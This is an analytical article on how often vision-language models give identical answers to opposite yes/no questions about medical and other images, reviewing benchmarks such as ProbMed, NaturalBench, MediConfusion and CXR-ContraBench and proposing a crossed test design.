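When a model answers yes to two questions about findings, the error is a false positive rather than a contradiction, as with the disease questions in *RadImageNet-VQA*. The model may have interpreted both questions correctly but misread the scan.

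ProbMed asks once per image whether the scan shows an abnormality, but it never asks the opposite question. The correct answer was yes for half of the images, and four of the twelve models scored between 50.00% and 50.31%, so they probably gave nearly every image the same answer. Also asking "Is this scan normal?" would have shown whether these models repeat one answer to any question or call every scan abnormal (or every scan normal).

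### Are the models really "worse than random"?

The study's title refers to the questions about findings and positions. Yan and colleagues report that random guessing scores 35.67% on findings and 36.48% on positions, and all twelve models scored lower on both. GPT-4V did best on findings, with 35.19%, and GPT-4o did best on positions, with 24.06%. Across all question types, though, the three best models scored between 55% and 56%, well above the 32.13% for random guessing, and only five of the twelve models did worse than guessing.

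Even for findings and positions, the published baselines seem too high. Answering by coin toss would get both questions right in 25% of pairs. Normal scans have no questions about position and only one, unpaired question about a finding, which a coin toss would get right half the time. The counts of yes and no answers imply that about 18% of the images are normal. Guessing should therefore score about 29.5% on findings and 25% on positions, unless the researchers defined random guessing differently. The 2024 version describes a stricter rule that would lower the baselines further, under which a model must correctly answer every question of one type about an image.

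Against these lower baselines, GPT-4V did better than chance on findings, and GPT-4o was at about chance on both findings and positions. That is still a poor result for a model that reads scans, but "no better than random" is a fairer description of the best models than "worse than random".

The weaker models scored far below chance on pairs largely because they gave the same answer to both questions, which has little to do with how much they know. LLaVA-v1 answered 50.05% of the position questions about chest X-rays correctly but got both right in only 0.11% of pairs. The formula gives an identical-answer rate of 99.9%, so almost no pairs could be fully right.

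The better models also gave the same answer to most of these position pairs, with calculated rates of 76% for GPT-4o and 79% for Gemini Pro. Yan and colleagues examined Gemini Pro's position errors, excluding images on which it had already failed easier questions, and found that in 77% of them it had accepted a false position. Most of its identical answers were therefore probably two yeses, which again are false alarms rather than contradictions.

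### Asking whether an image is normal and whether it is abnormal

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, April 2026) examines how much the wording of a prompt affects accuracy. It reports results for the questions "Is this image normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?", which were two of the six wordings tested. Each wording was used with and without the instruction "Answer in one word", making twelve prompts.

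The researchers tested two general models, LLaVA and Gemma, and a medical version of each, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. All four are small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and the two LLaVA models date from before 2025. The test used four kinds of images, with 50 diseased and 50 disease-free examples of each: chest X-rays for pneumonia, brain MRI scans for tumors, photographs of melanomas and harmless moles, and images of breast tissue for cancer. GPT-5.1 read every reply and recorded whether it meant disease was present or absent, so "no" to "Is this image normal?" counted as "disease".

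McLaughlin and colleagues report results for each question but don't compare the two answers about each image. In some cases, we can calculate from their totals how often the answers must have been identical. The calculation requires both accuracy and the F1 score, and it assumes that disease is the positive class for F1, which fits how they describe their data.

With the one-word instruction, LLaVA gave the same answer to both questions for between 41% and 49% of the 100 chest X-rays. When asked whether the image was normal, it was right about 55 images and had an F1 score of 53%. Only one combination of results fits both figures: it answered no for 25 of the diseased images and 20 of the healthy ones, or 45 in total. When asked whether the image was abnormal, it was right about 50 images and had an F1 score of 7%, which means it answered yes for only 4. If all 4 were among the 45, LLaVA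 answered no to both questions for the other 41. If none were, it answered no to both for 45 images and yes to both for 4, or 49 in total.

The table gives the results of this calculation for some of the other tests, with a range where rounding allows more than one combination.

| Model and images | No to "normal?" (of 100) | Yes to "abnormal?" (of 100) | Identical-answer rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
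| LLaVA-Med, chest X-rays | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med, chest X-rays, no one-word instruction | 100 | 6 | 94% |
| LLaVA, chest X-rays | 45 | 4 | 41–49% |
| LLaVA, brain MRI | 100 | 70–74 | 26–30% |
| LLaVA-Med, breast tissue | 49–51 | 96–98 | 45–55% |
| MedGemma, moles and melanomas | 100 | 99 | 1% |
| MedGemma, chest X-rays | 46–48 | 44 | 2–62% |

The first two rows compare LLaVA-Med's answers to the same questions about the same X-rays, with and without the one-word instruction. With the instruction, it called every X-ray abnormal, whichever question it was asked. Without it, the model still said that no X-ray was normal, but when asked whether they were abnormal, it said that 94 were not. The identical-answer rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. If a hospital tested LLaVA-Med with one-word answers and then let doctors read full replies, the test would not measure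 how often those replies contradict each other.

The rate of 0% in the first row is no sign of competence either. LLaVA-Med gave perfectly consistent answers, but it called the 50 healthy patients ill. MedGemma, a 2025 model, did almost the same with moles and melanomas. Its pair accuracy was 49%, nearly all of it from calling everything abnormal. (A harmless mole is also a doubtful example of a normal image, so some of those errors may be a matter of definition.)

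The repeated answer also varied. LLaVA mostly answered no to both questions about chest X-rays, while LLaVA-Med mostly answered yes to both questions about breast tissue, so a simple preference for yes can't explain both patterns.

A model's accuracy on each of two opposite questions does not determine how often it gives the same answer to both. On chest X-rays, MedGemma answered correctly for 70 images when asked whether they were normal and for 68 when asked whether they were abnormal. These scores are consistent with an identical-answer rate anywhere from 2%, if the errors on the two questions overlapped as much as possible, to 62%, if they never fell on the same image.

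All of these calculations depend on GPT-5.1 having interpreted the replies correctly. If it sometimes took a bare "No" to "Is this image normal?" to mean there was no disease, the rates would be wrong. Publishing the individual replies in pairs would let readers check whether this happened.

Refusals make it impossible to calculate how often some models give the same answer to opposite questions. Without the one-word instruction, LLaVA gave no usable answer to either question about any chest X-ray. MedGemma gave no usable answer for 39% of the X-rays when asked if they were normal and 22% when asked if they were abnormal. Dropping these replies would remove at least 39% of MedGemma's question pairs.

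### Newer and larger models on other pictures

The best figures for large models released in 2025 come from tests on optical illusions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* tests fifteen models on 27 illusions, such as two lines of equal length that look unequal. The researchers also altered the illusions to change the correct answer, and made versions without the misleading parts.

GPT-5 gave complementary answers in 92.32% of pairs, the highest figure the paper cites, and the same answer to both questions in the other 7.68%. It got both answers right in only 61.24% of pairs. The remaining 31.08% were coherent errors, in which both answers were wrong but didn't contradict each other. These made up about four in five of its failed pairs, and many probably came from the altered illusions. In a further analysis, GPT-5 got both answers right for 91.72% of the original illusions but only 4.45% of the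 altered ones, as if it had recognized a famous picture and given the answer that fit the original.

The three Claude models gave complementary answers in 86% to 89% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 88%. Scores did not rise consistently with size among the Qwen3-VL models. The model with 8 billion parameters scored 88.01%, the one with 32 billion scored 84.70%, and the one with 235 billion scored 88.43%.

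The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave identical answers in 46.82% of pairs. The researchers interpret this as a failure to handle opposite wording, giving the example of answering no to both "same?" and "different?" But answering by coin toss would give identical answers in 50% of pairs, so the figure alone can't show whether the model was repeating itself or answering almost at random.

The choice of images also affects the rate. GPT-5 gave complementary answers in 92.32% of pairs when the test included altered illusions with visual hints, such as grid lines, drawn over them. Without those images, the figure fell to 82.51%, which raises its identical-answer rate from about 8% to 17%. Leaving out one type of image changed the rate by about ten points, which is a good reason not to apply any of these figures to X-rays. The paper lists medical images as a subject for future work.

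Older small models did much worse on photographs. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) had models reply TRUE or FALSE to true statements about where objects were, then to the same statements reversed by swapping words such as "left" and "right". LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its reply for only 1.2% of the statements and Qwen-VL-chat for 3.1%, so they gave the same reply to both versions about 99% and 97% of the time. They also agreed with 78% and 75% of a separate set of plainly false statements, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear", which suggests that most of the identical replies were TRUE.

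The test was small, as the margin of error for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 0.2% to 6.4%, is consistent with one changed reply among about 84 statements. Even so, chance can't explain the result, because random answers would have changed about half the time. Thube also tested two models that score how well a text matches an image instead of writing answers. They changed their choice for 57% and 68% of the statements. Thube calls them far more robust, but the model that scored 57% may have been guessing, because its margin of error includes 50%.

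### Two missing comparisons

No published study seems to ask the leading models of 2026 both whether an image is normal and whether it is abnormal, then score the two answers together. McLaughlin and colleagues come closest, but they tested small models and reported results for each question separately. The large models in the illusion study contradicted themselves much less often than most of the models tested on VQA-RAD. This makes it reasonable to expect today's large models to do better on medical images than GPT-4o did in 2024, although no model appears in both studies and the difference could be partly due to the pictures.

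There also seems to be no published figure for radiologists. Lau and colleagues used reversed questions to compare one trainee with another, which doesn't show how often a single reader gives contradictory answers. A radiologist who saw both questions together would almost never answer yes to both, but might well do so for a borderline film if the questions came weeks apart.

Suppose that 10% of the films are so unclear that a radiologist would answer each question about them at random. The radiologist would then give identical answers to half of the pairs of opposite questions about those films, or 5% of all pairs. A model with the same rate on those films would be no less consistent than the radiologist. An overall rate of 30% would be hard to excuse this way, because 60% of the films would have to be that unclear.

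## What can be inferred when both answers are the same?

Two identical answers prove that the model made an error, but not that it ignored the image. It may have detected a patient's pneumonia and then missed the difference between "abnormal" and "normal" in the questions.

### The argument and its missing premise

The reasoning behind the test has four steps:

1. The questions contradict each other, so exactly one of them deserves a yes.
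2. A model that judged the image and understood both questions would answer yes to one and no to the other.
3. The model gave both questions the same answer.
4. Therefore, the model failed to judge the image or failed to understand at least one of the questions.

Judging the image here means reaching the same conclusion about it in every conversation. A model that leans toward "abnormal" in one conversation and "normal" in the next hasn't judged the image in this sense, even if it used the image both times.

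To conclude that the model ignored the image, we must also assume that nothing else went wrong. The model must have understood both questions and been able to reach a verdict if it had used the image. A contradictory pair can't support this assumption, because the tester never changes the image.

Suppose a model recognizes pneumonia perfectly but interprets "normal" as "abnormal". Given 50 X-rays with pneumonia and 50 healthy ones, it answers yes to both "Is this image normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?" for every X-ray with pneumonia, and no to both for every healthy one. Its identical-answer rate is 100%, the same as that of a program that always answers yes. But the model's answers all depend on the image, and it always answers "Is this image abnormal?" correctly.

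*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* attributes identical answers to weak handling of language. That conclusion needs a further premise, because a model that always answers yes may understand the questions but have no information about the image.

### Other explanations for identical answers

The table lists six explanations and the answers each would produce, with the answer to "Is this image abnormal?" first.

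| Explanation | Abnormal image | Normal image | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | The same answer to unrelated yes/no questions |
| Misread negation ("normal" taken as "abnormal") | Yes, yes | No, no | The answers change with the image but not with the wording |
| Agreement bias | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | A switch to no when "no" would express agreement |
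| Weak visual evidence overridden by a default yes | Yes, yes if the disease is subtle; yes, no if it is obvious | Yes, yes if the image is borderline; no, yes if it is clearly healthy | Contradictions concentrated in difficult images |
| Badly written pair | Varies | Varies | Careful human readers also give identical answers |
| Parsing error | Varies | Varies | No contradiction when a person reads the full replies |

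A model may also always answer no, in which case every "yes" in that row becomes "no". The tendency to answer yes is better documented. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, describe it as a common failure of models such as LLaVA and trace it to training data in which the answer to most yes/no questions was yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), however, notes that researchers have only tentatively blamed unbalanced training data and have done little to investigate the mechanism.

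Agreement bias and a constant yes produce the same answers until the tester changes the form of the question. If the tester asks "This image isn't normal, is it?", a model that agrees with the suggestion will answer no, while a model with a constant answer will still answer yes. The two tendencies can occur separately in practice, since Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that text-only models leaned toward no whether or not that meant agreeing. Misread negation would produce a different pattern of answers, and *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests for a version of it by counting how often a model picks "No edema" instead of "edema" when asked which finding is absent.

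When a judgment is overridden, it is hardest to say whether the model used or ignored the image. In the earlier example of probability margins, a lean of 2 toward yes outweighed a lean of 1 toward "abnormal". If the lean toward "abnormal" came from a faint shadow on the X-ray, the shadow did affect the model's probabilities, but not enough to change its answers. A larger shadow that added a lean of 3 would have produced the right answers.

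Parsing errors can hide contradictions as well as create them. McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to read replies about chest X-rays, but their instructions have no rule for a bare "Yes" or "No". If GPT-5.1 took every "Yes" to mean disease, a model that answered yes to both questions would appear to call the X-ray abnormal both times, and the contradiction would not be counted. This could explain LLaVA-Med's calculated identical-answer rate of 0% with one-word answers, in which case the true rate would be close to 100%.

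Several of these explanations can apply to the same model. It might misinterpret "free of abnormalities" and tend to answer yes on difficult films, yet correctly answer questions that use "normal" and "abnormal" on easy ones. A single identical-answer rate does not separate these behaviors.

### Opposite answers can also be independent of the image

A model that calls every image abnormal answers yes when asked whether an image is abnormal and no when asked whether it is normal. These answers never contradict each other, but the model would give the same two answers about a healthy chest or a blank image.

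Software can also produce this kind of coherence. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (2023) notes that flipping one of the answers is a trivial way to repair an inconsistent yes/no pair. If a model always answers yes, a rule that flips the second answer would produce one yes and one no for every image. The identical-answer rate would fall from 100% to 0% without the model learning anything about the images.

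As with the VQA-RAD pairs, a model can also give opposite answers just by reacting to words such as "not" or "absent". Gurram (2026) raises this objection to medical benchmarks that change the question and keep the image fixed, in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*. When a model correctly answers no in such a test, the result doesn't show whether the answer came from the image or the wording.

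A model can also use the image without using the relevant part of it. GPT-5 tended to give the textbook answer to altered illusions however strong the alteration was, even for changes that people reliably notice. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* also tested a prompt that told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. With this prompt, GPT-5's pair accuracy rose by 64 percentage points on altered size illusions but fell by 84 on the originals. The paper interprets this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. However, GPT-5 may have just replaced one default answer, "same", with another, "different". Careful comparison should have kept its answers on the originals correct, unless the illusions fooled the model as they fool people.

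A model that defaults to the word "yes" gives the same answer to both questions and so contradicts itself, but a model that defaults to a diagnosis of "normal" answers them consistently. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* measures the tendency to assume normal anatomy with a "bias rate", the share of answers about atypical images that describe the usual anatomy instead. A model with a high bias rate could pass a test of contradictory pairs without ever contradicting itself.

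### How much evidence do identical answers provide?

Identical answers to both questions can still be evidence that a model's answers didn't depend on the image. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often identical answers occur when the answers don't depend on the image than when they do.

Suppose that in 40% of pairs, the model's answers would be the same whatever the image. In those pairs it gives identical answers 60% of the time, and in the rest only 15% of the time. Out of 1,000 pairs, we would expect:

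| | Identical answers | Opposite answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-independent | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Image-dependent | 90 | 510 | 600 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

If a tester picks one of the 330 pairs with identical answers, the probability that it is image-independent is 240/330, or about 73%. This is Bayes' rule:

P(independent | identical) = (0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.15) ≈ 0.73

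So identical answers raise the probability that the model ignored the image from 40% to 73%, but in more than a quarter of these pairs it did not ignore the image. Opposite answers lower the probability to 160/670, or about 24%, so they don't rule out that the model ignored the image.

This result depends on the assumptions. If only 10% of pairs were image-independent, identical answers would raise the probability that a pair is image-independent from 10% to about 31%. If the model misread negation so often that image-dependent pairs also had identical answers 60% of the time, the probability would stay at 40%, and the test would provide no evidence about image use.

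Identical answers, which contradict each other, can even be evidence that the image affected the model's answers. Suppose most of the image-independent pairs come from a habit of calling everything abnormal, so that only 5% of them have identical answers. With the other numbers unchanged, identical answers would lower the probability of image-independence from 40% to 18%.

Repeating the test on the same image doesn't necessarily strengthen the conclusion. If a second pair of questions were independent evidence of the same strength, two contradictions would raise the probability from 73% to about 91%. But a model that misreads "normal" once will probably misread it again, so the second contradiction adds little.

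Contradictory pairs alone are not enough to estimate any of these percentages. A tester also has to vary or remove the image. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) compares results with and without images, and Gurram erases the disease from the picture.

### The crossed test

The simplest way to add the missing information is to ask both questions about a second image with the opposite diagnosis. The correct answers then form a square:

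| | "Is this image abnormal?" | "Is this image normal?" |
|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal image** | Yes | No |
| **Normal image** | No | Yes |

The tester asks each of the four questions in a separate conversation and gives a point only if all four answers are right. A deterministic answerer, which always gives the same answer to the same input, can't earn this point if it ignores either the image or the polarity.

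If the answerer ignores the image, it gives the same answer to "Is this image abnormal?" in both rows. The correct answers in that column are yes and no, so it gets exactly one right. The same is true of the other column, so it gets two out of four right in total. If it ignores polarity, it treats the two questions as one and gives both the same answer within each row. The correct answers in each row are also one yes and one no, so it again gets exactly two right.

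An answerer that tosses a fair coin for each question has a (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, chance of getting all four right. Preferring one answer doesn't improve its chances. If it is blind to the image and answers yes to one of the questions with probability *p*, it gets both cells in that column right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. With two columns, the limit is 1/16, or 6.25%, if its answers are independent across conversations. The same reasoning applied to the rows gives the same limit for an answerer that is blind to polarity.

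However, 6.25% is too low a baseline for a model that rarely contradicts itself. Suppose a model classifies each image as normal or abnormal based on an irrelevant detail, then answers both questions accordingly. If its classification is right half the time, it will get both images right, and thus all four answers, 25% of the time.

How much the crossed score adds also depends on how testers pair the images. If they match abnormal and normal images at random, the expected score is the pair accuracy on abnormal images multiplied by the pair accuracy on normal ones. A model with 80% on one group and 60% on the other would average 48%, and a model that calls everything abnormal would score 100% × 0% = 0%. With random matching, the crossed score mainly summarizes two figures that testers should report anyway. It adds more when the two images are closely matched, for example by hospital, scanner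 and the patient's position.

Matching also guards against shortcuts such as hospital labels. If all the abnormal films came from one hospital and all the normal films from another, a model could score four out of four by using the labels alone. Gurram raises the same concern about tests that swap the whole image, because the answer may change because of the picture's general appearance rather than the disease. A perfect crossed score therefore shows that the answers depend on the image and the polarity of the question, but it doesn't show which part of the image affected them.

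### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses the crossed design with everyday photographs. Each item has two similar photographs and two questions, and switching either the photograph or the question changes the correct answer. The researchers looked for pairs of photographs that image-matching models confused, for example by matching one photograph with the other's caption. ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions, and the researchers kept a question only if two people agreed on the answers.

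As in ProbMed, most of the paired questions aren't true opposites. They have opposite answers for these two photographs, but the correct answer to both might be yes for a third photograph.

The table shows some of the results, including those for 2025 models that the researchers added later. The last two columns are calculated with the formula *I* = 2 × (*A* − *P*), using the published scores for answering both questions about one photograph correctly and for answering one question correctly about both photographs. The calculations assume that every reply was readable.

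| | Single answers right | All four right | Same answer to both questions (calculated) | Same answer for both photographs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5% | 92.1% | 5% | 6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 22% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 30% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 14.8% | 49% | 59% |
| Coin tosses | 50.0% | 6.3% | 50% | 50% |

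All but one of the models in the paper repeated an answer slightly more often when the photograph changed than when the question changed. A tester who only asked two questions about each photograph would have missed this more frequent error. People rarely repeated an answer in either situation, which shows that the items are not inherently confusing.

A model that repeats an answer may still have been influenced by the photograph. A model normally gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, but in a further experiment the researchers shifted the cutoff separately for each item until the model gave each of the two answers twice. GPT-4o's score for all four answers rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%.

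Part of this gain is automatic. There are only six ways to give each answer twice, so guessing would now get all four right about 17% of the time instead of 6%. The new scores are still far above that. For LLaVA-1.5, the photographs had often moved the probabilities in the right direction, but a strong default kept the answer the same, as with the faint shadow on the X-ray. The adjustment wouldn't solve this problem in a clinic, because it requires knowing in advance which images belong together and that their answers differ.

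### MediConfusion

The closest medical counterpart is *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2025), which has 176 pairs of radiology images. Each pair has one question with two possible answers, and the correct answer is different for the two images. The benchmark never reverses the question, so it amounts to one column of the crossed test. It can show that a model repeats an answer when the image changes, but not whether the model would answer the opposite question correctly.

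Sepehri and colleagues chose pairs of images that look clearly different to people but have nearly the same representation in BiomedCLIP, a program that converts medical images into numbers. GPT-4 wrote questions from the captions, and a radiologist revised them and removed poor ones. The "confusion score" is the share of pairs, excluding those with unusable replies, in which a model gives the same answer for both images.

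| Model | Right for both images | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.55% | 67.05% |
| o1 | 21.59% | 72.99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.89% | 58.52% |
| GPT-4o | 18.75% | 75.00% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.52% | 84.09% |
| Random guessing | 25.00% | 50.00% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't show how current systems perform. In the paper's results, Gemini 2.0 Flash is the one exception to the abstract's claim that every available model did worse than random guessing. It got 52 pairs right, where guessing would get 44 on average, but the difference is small enough to be luck.

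The medical models did worst. Under every scoring method, LLaVA-Med got at most 1.14% of pairs right and gave the same answer for both images in at least 95% of pairs. LLaVA-Med processes images with BiomedCLIP, and Sepehri and colleagues selected these images because BiomedCLIP barely distinguishes them. The model may therefore have used all the information it received and still been unable to tell the two images apart. This is a weakness in perception, and the repeated answers don't show that the model ignored the images. The results are also weak evidence of how often it would repeat itself on ordinary pairs of images.

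Sepehri and colleagues suggest that Gemini 1.5 Pro's low confusion score may mean it could distinguish the images but lacked the medical knowledge to answer correctly. However, it got 51% of individual questions right, so nearly random answers would explain the low score equally well.

The scoring method also affected the results. On the same images and questions, Molmo, a general model, got both answers right in 9.66% of pairs when it wrote out its choice, but in only 0.57% when the researchers took the letter with the highest probability as its answer. Its confusion score rose from 86% to 98%.

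*DoubleTake* (Patel and Patel, 2026) later reported better scores on the same images with a method that compares each one with three reference images. With GPT-4o, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 18.75% to 27.84%, and the share with identical answers fell from 75% to 49%. With a Gemini 2.0 model, the share with both right reached 43.75%. But when the two answers in a pair are the same, the method shows the model both images together and lets it revise its answers. This makes the task easier than judging one image at a time, as a model would for a single patient.

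GPT-4o's accuracy on single images fell slightly, from 56.25% to 55.11%. The number of pairs with both answers right rose from 33 to 49, but the number with both wrong also rose, from 11 to at least 23. Many identical answers had become opposite ones, but the model was no better at reading individual images.

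## Can misread negation or agreement with the question explain identical answers?

A model that overlooks the word "no" will treat "Is there an effusion?" and "Is there no effusion?" as the same question and give both the same answer. Misread negation explains contradictions for only some pairs, however, because questions such as "Is this image normal?" contain no negation. A tendency to answer yes, or to answer no, can produce contradictions with any wording. There is good evidence that models both misread negation and favor one answer, though almost all of it comes from other kinds of test.

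### How "effusion" and "no effusion" can look alike

The clearest evidence on negation comes from models that match images with text rather than answer questions. CLIP, a widely used one, turns an image and a sentence each into a list of numbers, then scores how similar the lists are. To classify an X-ray, a tester compares the X-ray's similarity scores for two sentences, such as "There is pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion".

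CLIP learned from pictures and their captions, which rarely mention what a picture lacks, so the word "effusion" affects the score much more than the word "no" does. Suppose a film with an effusion scores 0.31 for "There is pleural effusion" and 0.28 for "There is no pleural effusion", while a clear film scores 0.24 and 0.23. The model picks the first sentence for both films.

NegBench is a 2025 benchmark covering photographs, videos and medical images. According to *CXR-ContraBench*, NegBench showed that CLIP-type models can give a statement and its negation nearly the same representation.

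This result doesn't necessarily apply to models that answer questions. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses CLIP only to process the image, and a separate language model processes the question. That language model was trained on far more text containing negation than CLIP was. If it misreads "no effusion", the cause must be something other than how CLIP represents sentences.

### The same finding with and without "no"

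When a model gets "no pneumonia" wrong, it may have misread the word "no", or it may be unable to recognize pneumonia. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, tried to separate these explanations with MedNeg-Bench, which describes the same X-ray with and without negation.

The benchmark uses 6,965 chest X-ray studies, each with at least two conditions present and three absent. Two radiologists helped choose an affirmative phrase for each absent condition, such as "normal heart size" for "no cardiomegaly". One language model then wrote multiple-choice questions containing negations, and another replaced the negations with the affirmative phrases. The wrong options change some conditions from present to absent or the reverse.

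All seven medical models tested, including BioMedCLIP and MedCLIP, did worse on the version with negations. The gap for the ordinary CLIP model was 15.4 percentage points. The likely reason is that "no pneumonia", unlike "aerated alveoli", shares its most important word with "pneumonia".

Some of the affirmative phrases aren't true equivalents. For example, a lung without pneumonia can still be full of fluid, and "aerated alveoli" would describe it poorly. But this flaw should have made the affirmative version harder, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

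In a separate test, the negation could also apply to the place or severity of a finding, as in "Consolidation not in the right lower lobe". CLIP picked the right description from five to seven options 24.6% of the time, compared with 14% to 20% for random guessing. Without negation, it scored 46.2%. BioMedCLIP, trained on biomedical figures and captions, scored 46.5% with negation, so medical training seems to help.

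CLIP does represent the two sentences differently, however. When Abbasi and colleagues compared its scores for "There is [condition]" and "There is no [condition]", it reached an average AUC of 0.842, even though it had no special training on X-rays. Given one film with the condition and one without, the scores put them in the right order about 84% of the time. But a model can rank films well and still pick the same sentence for all of them. In the invented example above, "effusion" scores higher than "no effusion" by 0.03 on the first film and by only 0.01 on the clear film, so the model ranks the two films correctly but picks "effusion" for both.

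### Choosing "No consolidation" when the film shows consolidation

*CXR-ContraBench* tests negation in models that do answer questions. Its question is "Which of the following findings is present on this chest X-ray study?", and the three options are a finding that the film shows, the same finding with "No" in front, and a different finding. A model that picks "No consolidation" for a film with consolidation has stated the opposite of what the film shows, which the paper calls a reversal.

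The main test has 235 questions about chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. The last column may include some unreadable replies.

| Model | Accuracy | Right | Reversals | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 31.49% | 74 | 153 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.21% | 71 | 153 | 11 |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.91% | 122 | 105 | 8 |
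| GPT-4o | 62.55% | 147 | 25 | 63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.60% | 133 | 27 | 75 |
| CheXagent | 37.87% | 89 | 7 | 139 |
| LLaVA-Med | 74.04% | 174 | 0 | 61 |

MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL date from 2025, and the other models are older. MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL picked the negated option in 65% of questions. Chance can't explain this, since a repeat with 135,754 questions gave similar rates of 63% for MedGemma-4B and 65% for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-Med made no reversals here, but it made 25 in another set of 396 questions about findings that were present.

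The rate of reversals depended heavily on the finding. MedGemma-4B picked the negated option for all 31 films with consolidation but for only 7 of the 62 with atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). A habit of picking the option in a certain position wouldn't produce this difference. The wording of the negated option also mattered. MedGemma-4B's reversals rose from 153 to 215 with "No evidence of" the finding and fell to 124 with "is not present". Qwen2.5-VL had its most reversals, 188, with "is not present".

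On questions where the models made a reversal, MedGemma-4B gave the negated option an average of about 120 times the probability of the correct one, and Qwen2.5-VL gave it about 60 times.

The reversal counts are more reliable than the accuracies, because the third option appears to be another finding that the film shows. If that option had to be false, a study would have needed only one present finding and one absent finding, and at least 132 of the 200 studies had both. Yet the researchers could write these questions for only 82 studies. If the third option was true, GPT-4o may have named a real finding in many of the 63 replies that were neither right nor reversals.

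### Did the models recognize the finding?

MedGemma-4B chose either the correct finding or its negation in 227 of the 235 questions. The paper takes this kind of result as a sign that the model selected the right finding but then chose the wrong form of it. But the correct finding is also the only one that appears twice among the options, so a model could select it based on the repetition, without using the image.

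A control experiment partly addresses this. For 210 of the questions, the researchers replaced the options with the correct finding and two findings that the film didn't show. None of the new options contained "No".

| Model | Accuracy with a negated option | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 30.00% | 56.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.00% | 46.19% |
| MedGemma-27B | 50.95% | 60.95% |
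| GPT-4o | 62.38% | 45.71% |

Three of the four models improved without the negated option, so it had caused many of their errors. But all four evidently had trouble recognizing the findings as well. If negation had been their only problem, they should have scored close to 100% without it, but none exceeded 61%, and guessing would score 33%.

GPT-4o did worse without the negated option. The paper suggests that the model may have used this option to rule out answers. It may also have lost the hint that came from seeing the correct finding twice.

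### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

The researchers also told three models to reason step by step before answering. The table shows how many times each model picked the negated option, without and with reasoning. The last two columns come from questions that asked which finding was *absent*.

| Model | Present, CheXpert (235) | Absent, CheXpert (507) | Absent, OpenI (359) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 153 → 122 | 351 → 282 | 79 → 177 |
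| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 153 → 57 | 504 → 368 | 311 → 288 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0 → 0 | 42 → 446 | 4 → 218 |

Reasoning reduced but didn't eliminate the reversals in the first column. On the questions about absent findings, it made LLaVA-Med much worse and had mixed effects on MedGemma-4B. The researchers used one fixed reasoning prompt for each type of test, so a different prompt might change the results.

The questions about absent findings are weaker evidence of misread negation. When edema is absent, the scoring accepts only "edema" and counts "No edema" as a contradiction, though many people would consider "No edema" a reasonable answer to "Which of the following findings is absent?" GPT-4o picked the negated option in 470 of the 507 CheXpert questions. Adding an instruction about how to treat present and absent findings reduced this to 135, and reduced the count on the OpenI questions from 284 to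 1. Most of GPT-4o's "contradictions" were therefore probably misunderstandings of the format. The same instruction raised MedGemma-4B's count on CheXpert from 351 to 406.

### What the multiple-choice results say about yes/no pairs

A reversal in *CXR-ContraBench* is a single wrong choice among options that the model sees together, not a pair of separate answers. Suppose a model picks "No consolidation" for a film with consolidation. Its answers to a contradictory pair about the same film would depend on why it made that choice:

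| Reason for picking "No consolidation" | "Is consolidation present?" | "Is consolidation absent?" |
|---|---|---|
| It reads "no consolidation" as "consolidation" | Yes | Yes |
| It favors answers containing "no" | No | No |
| It doesn't detect the consolidation | No | Yes |

The first row applies only if the model also confuses "absent" with "present", which a model that only overlooks the word "no" might not do. In the third row, the two answers are wrong but don't contradict each other. So we can't infer MedGemma-4B's identical-answer rate even from its reversal rate of 65%.

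The test also includes no questions about films without the named finding. On such a film, a model that reads "absent" as "present" would answer no to both questions, and so would a model that favors "no". The two models' answers would differ only on the film with consolidation.

The multiple-choice results do show that a small difference in wording can affect a model's answer more than the finding itself. This makes it plausible that some models contradict themselves on "present" and "absent" even when they can detect the disease. The results are weaker evidence about "normal" and "abnormal", which are two ordinary adjectives. A model might still confuse them, but it would have to mistake a word for its opposite rather than overlook a "no".

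### Do language models lean toward yes?

People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Braun expected language models to have the same bias and asked five of them differently worded questions about the same texts. For a contract clause, the neutral question was "What kind of clause is this?", with the answers "Valid" and "Void". In other versions, Braun asked whether the clause was valid or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

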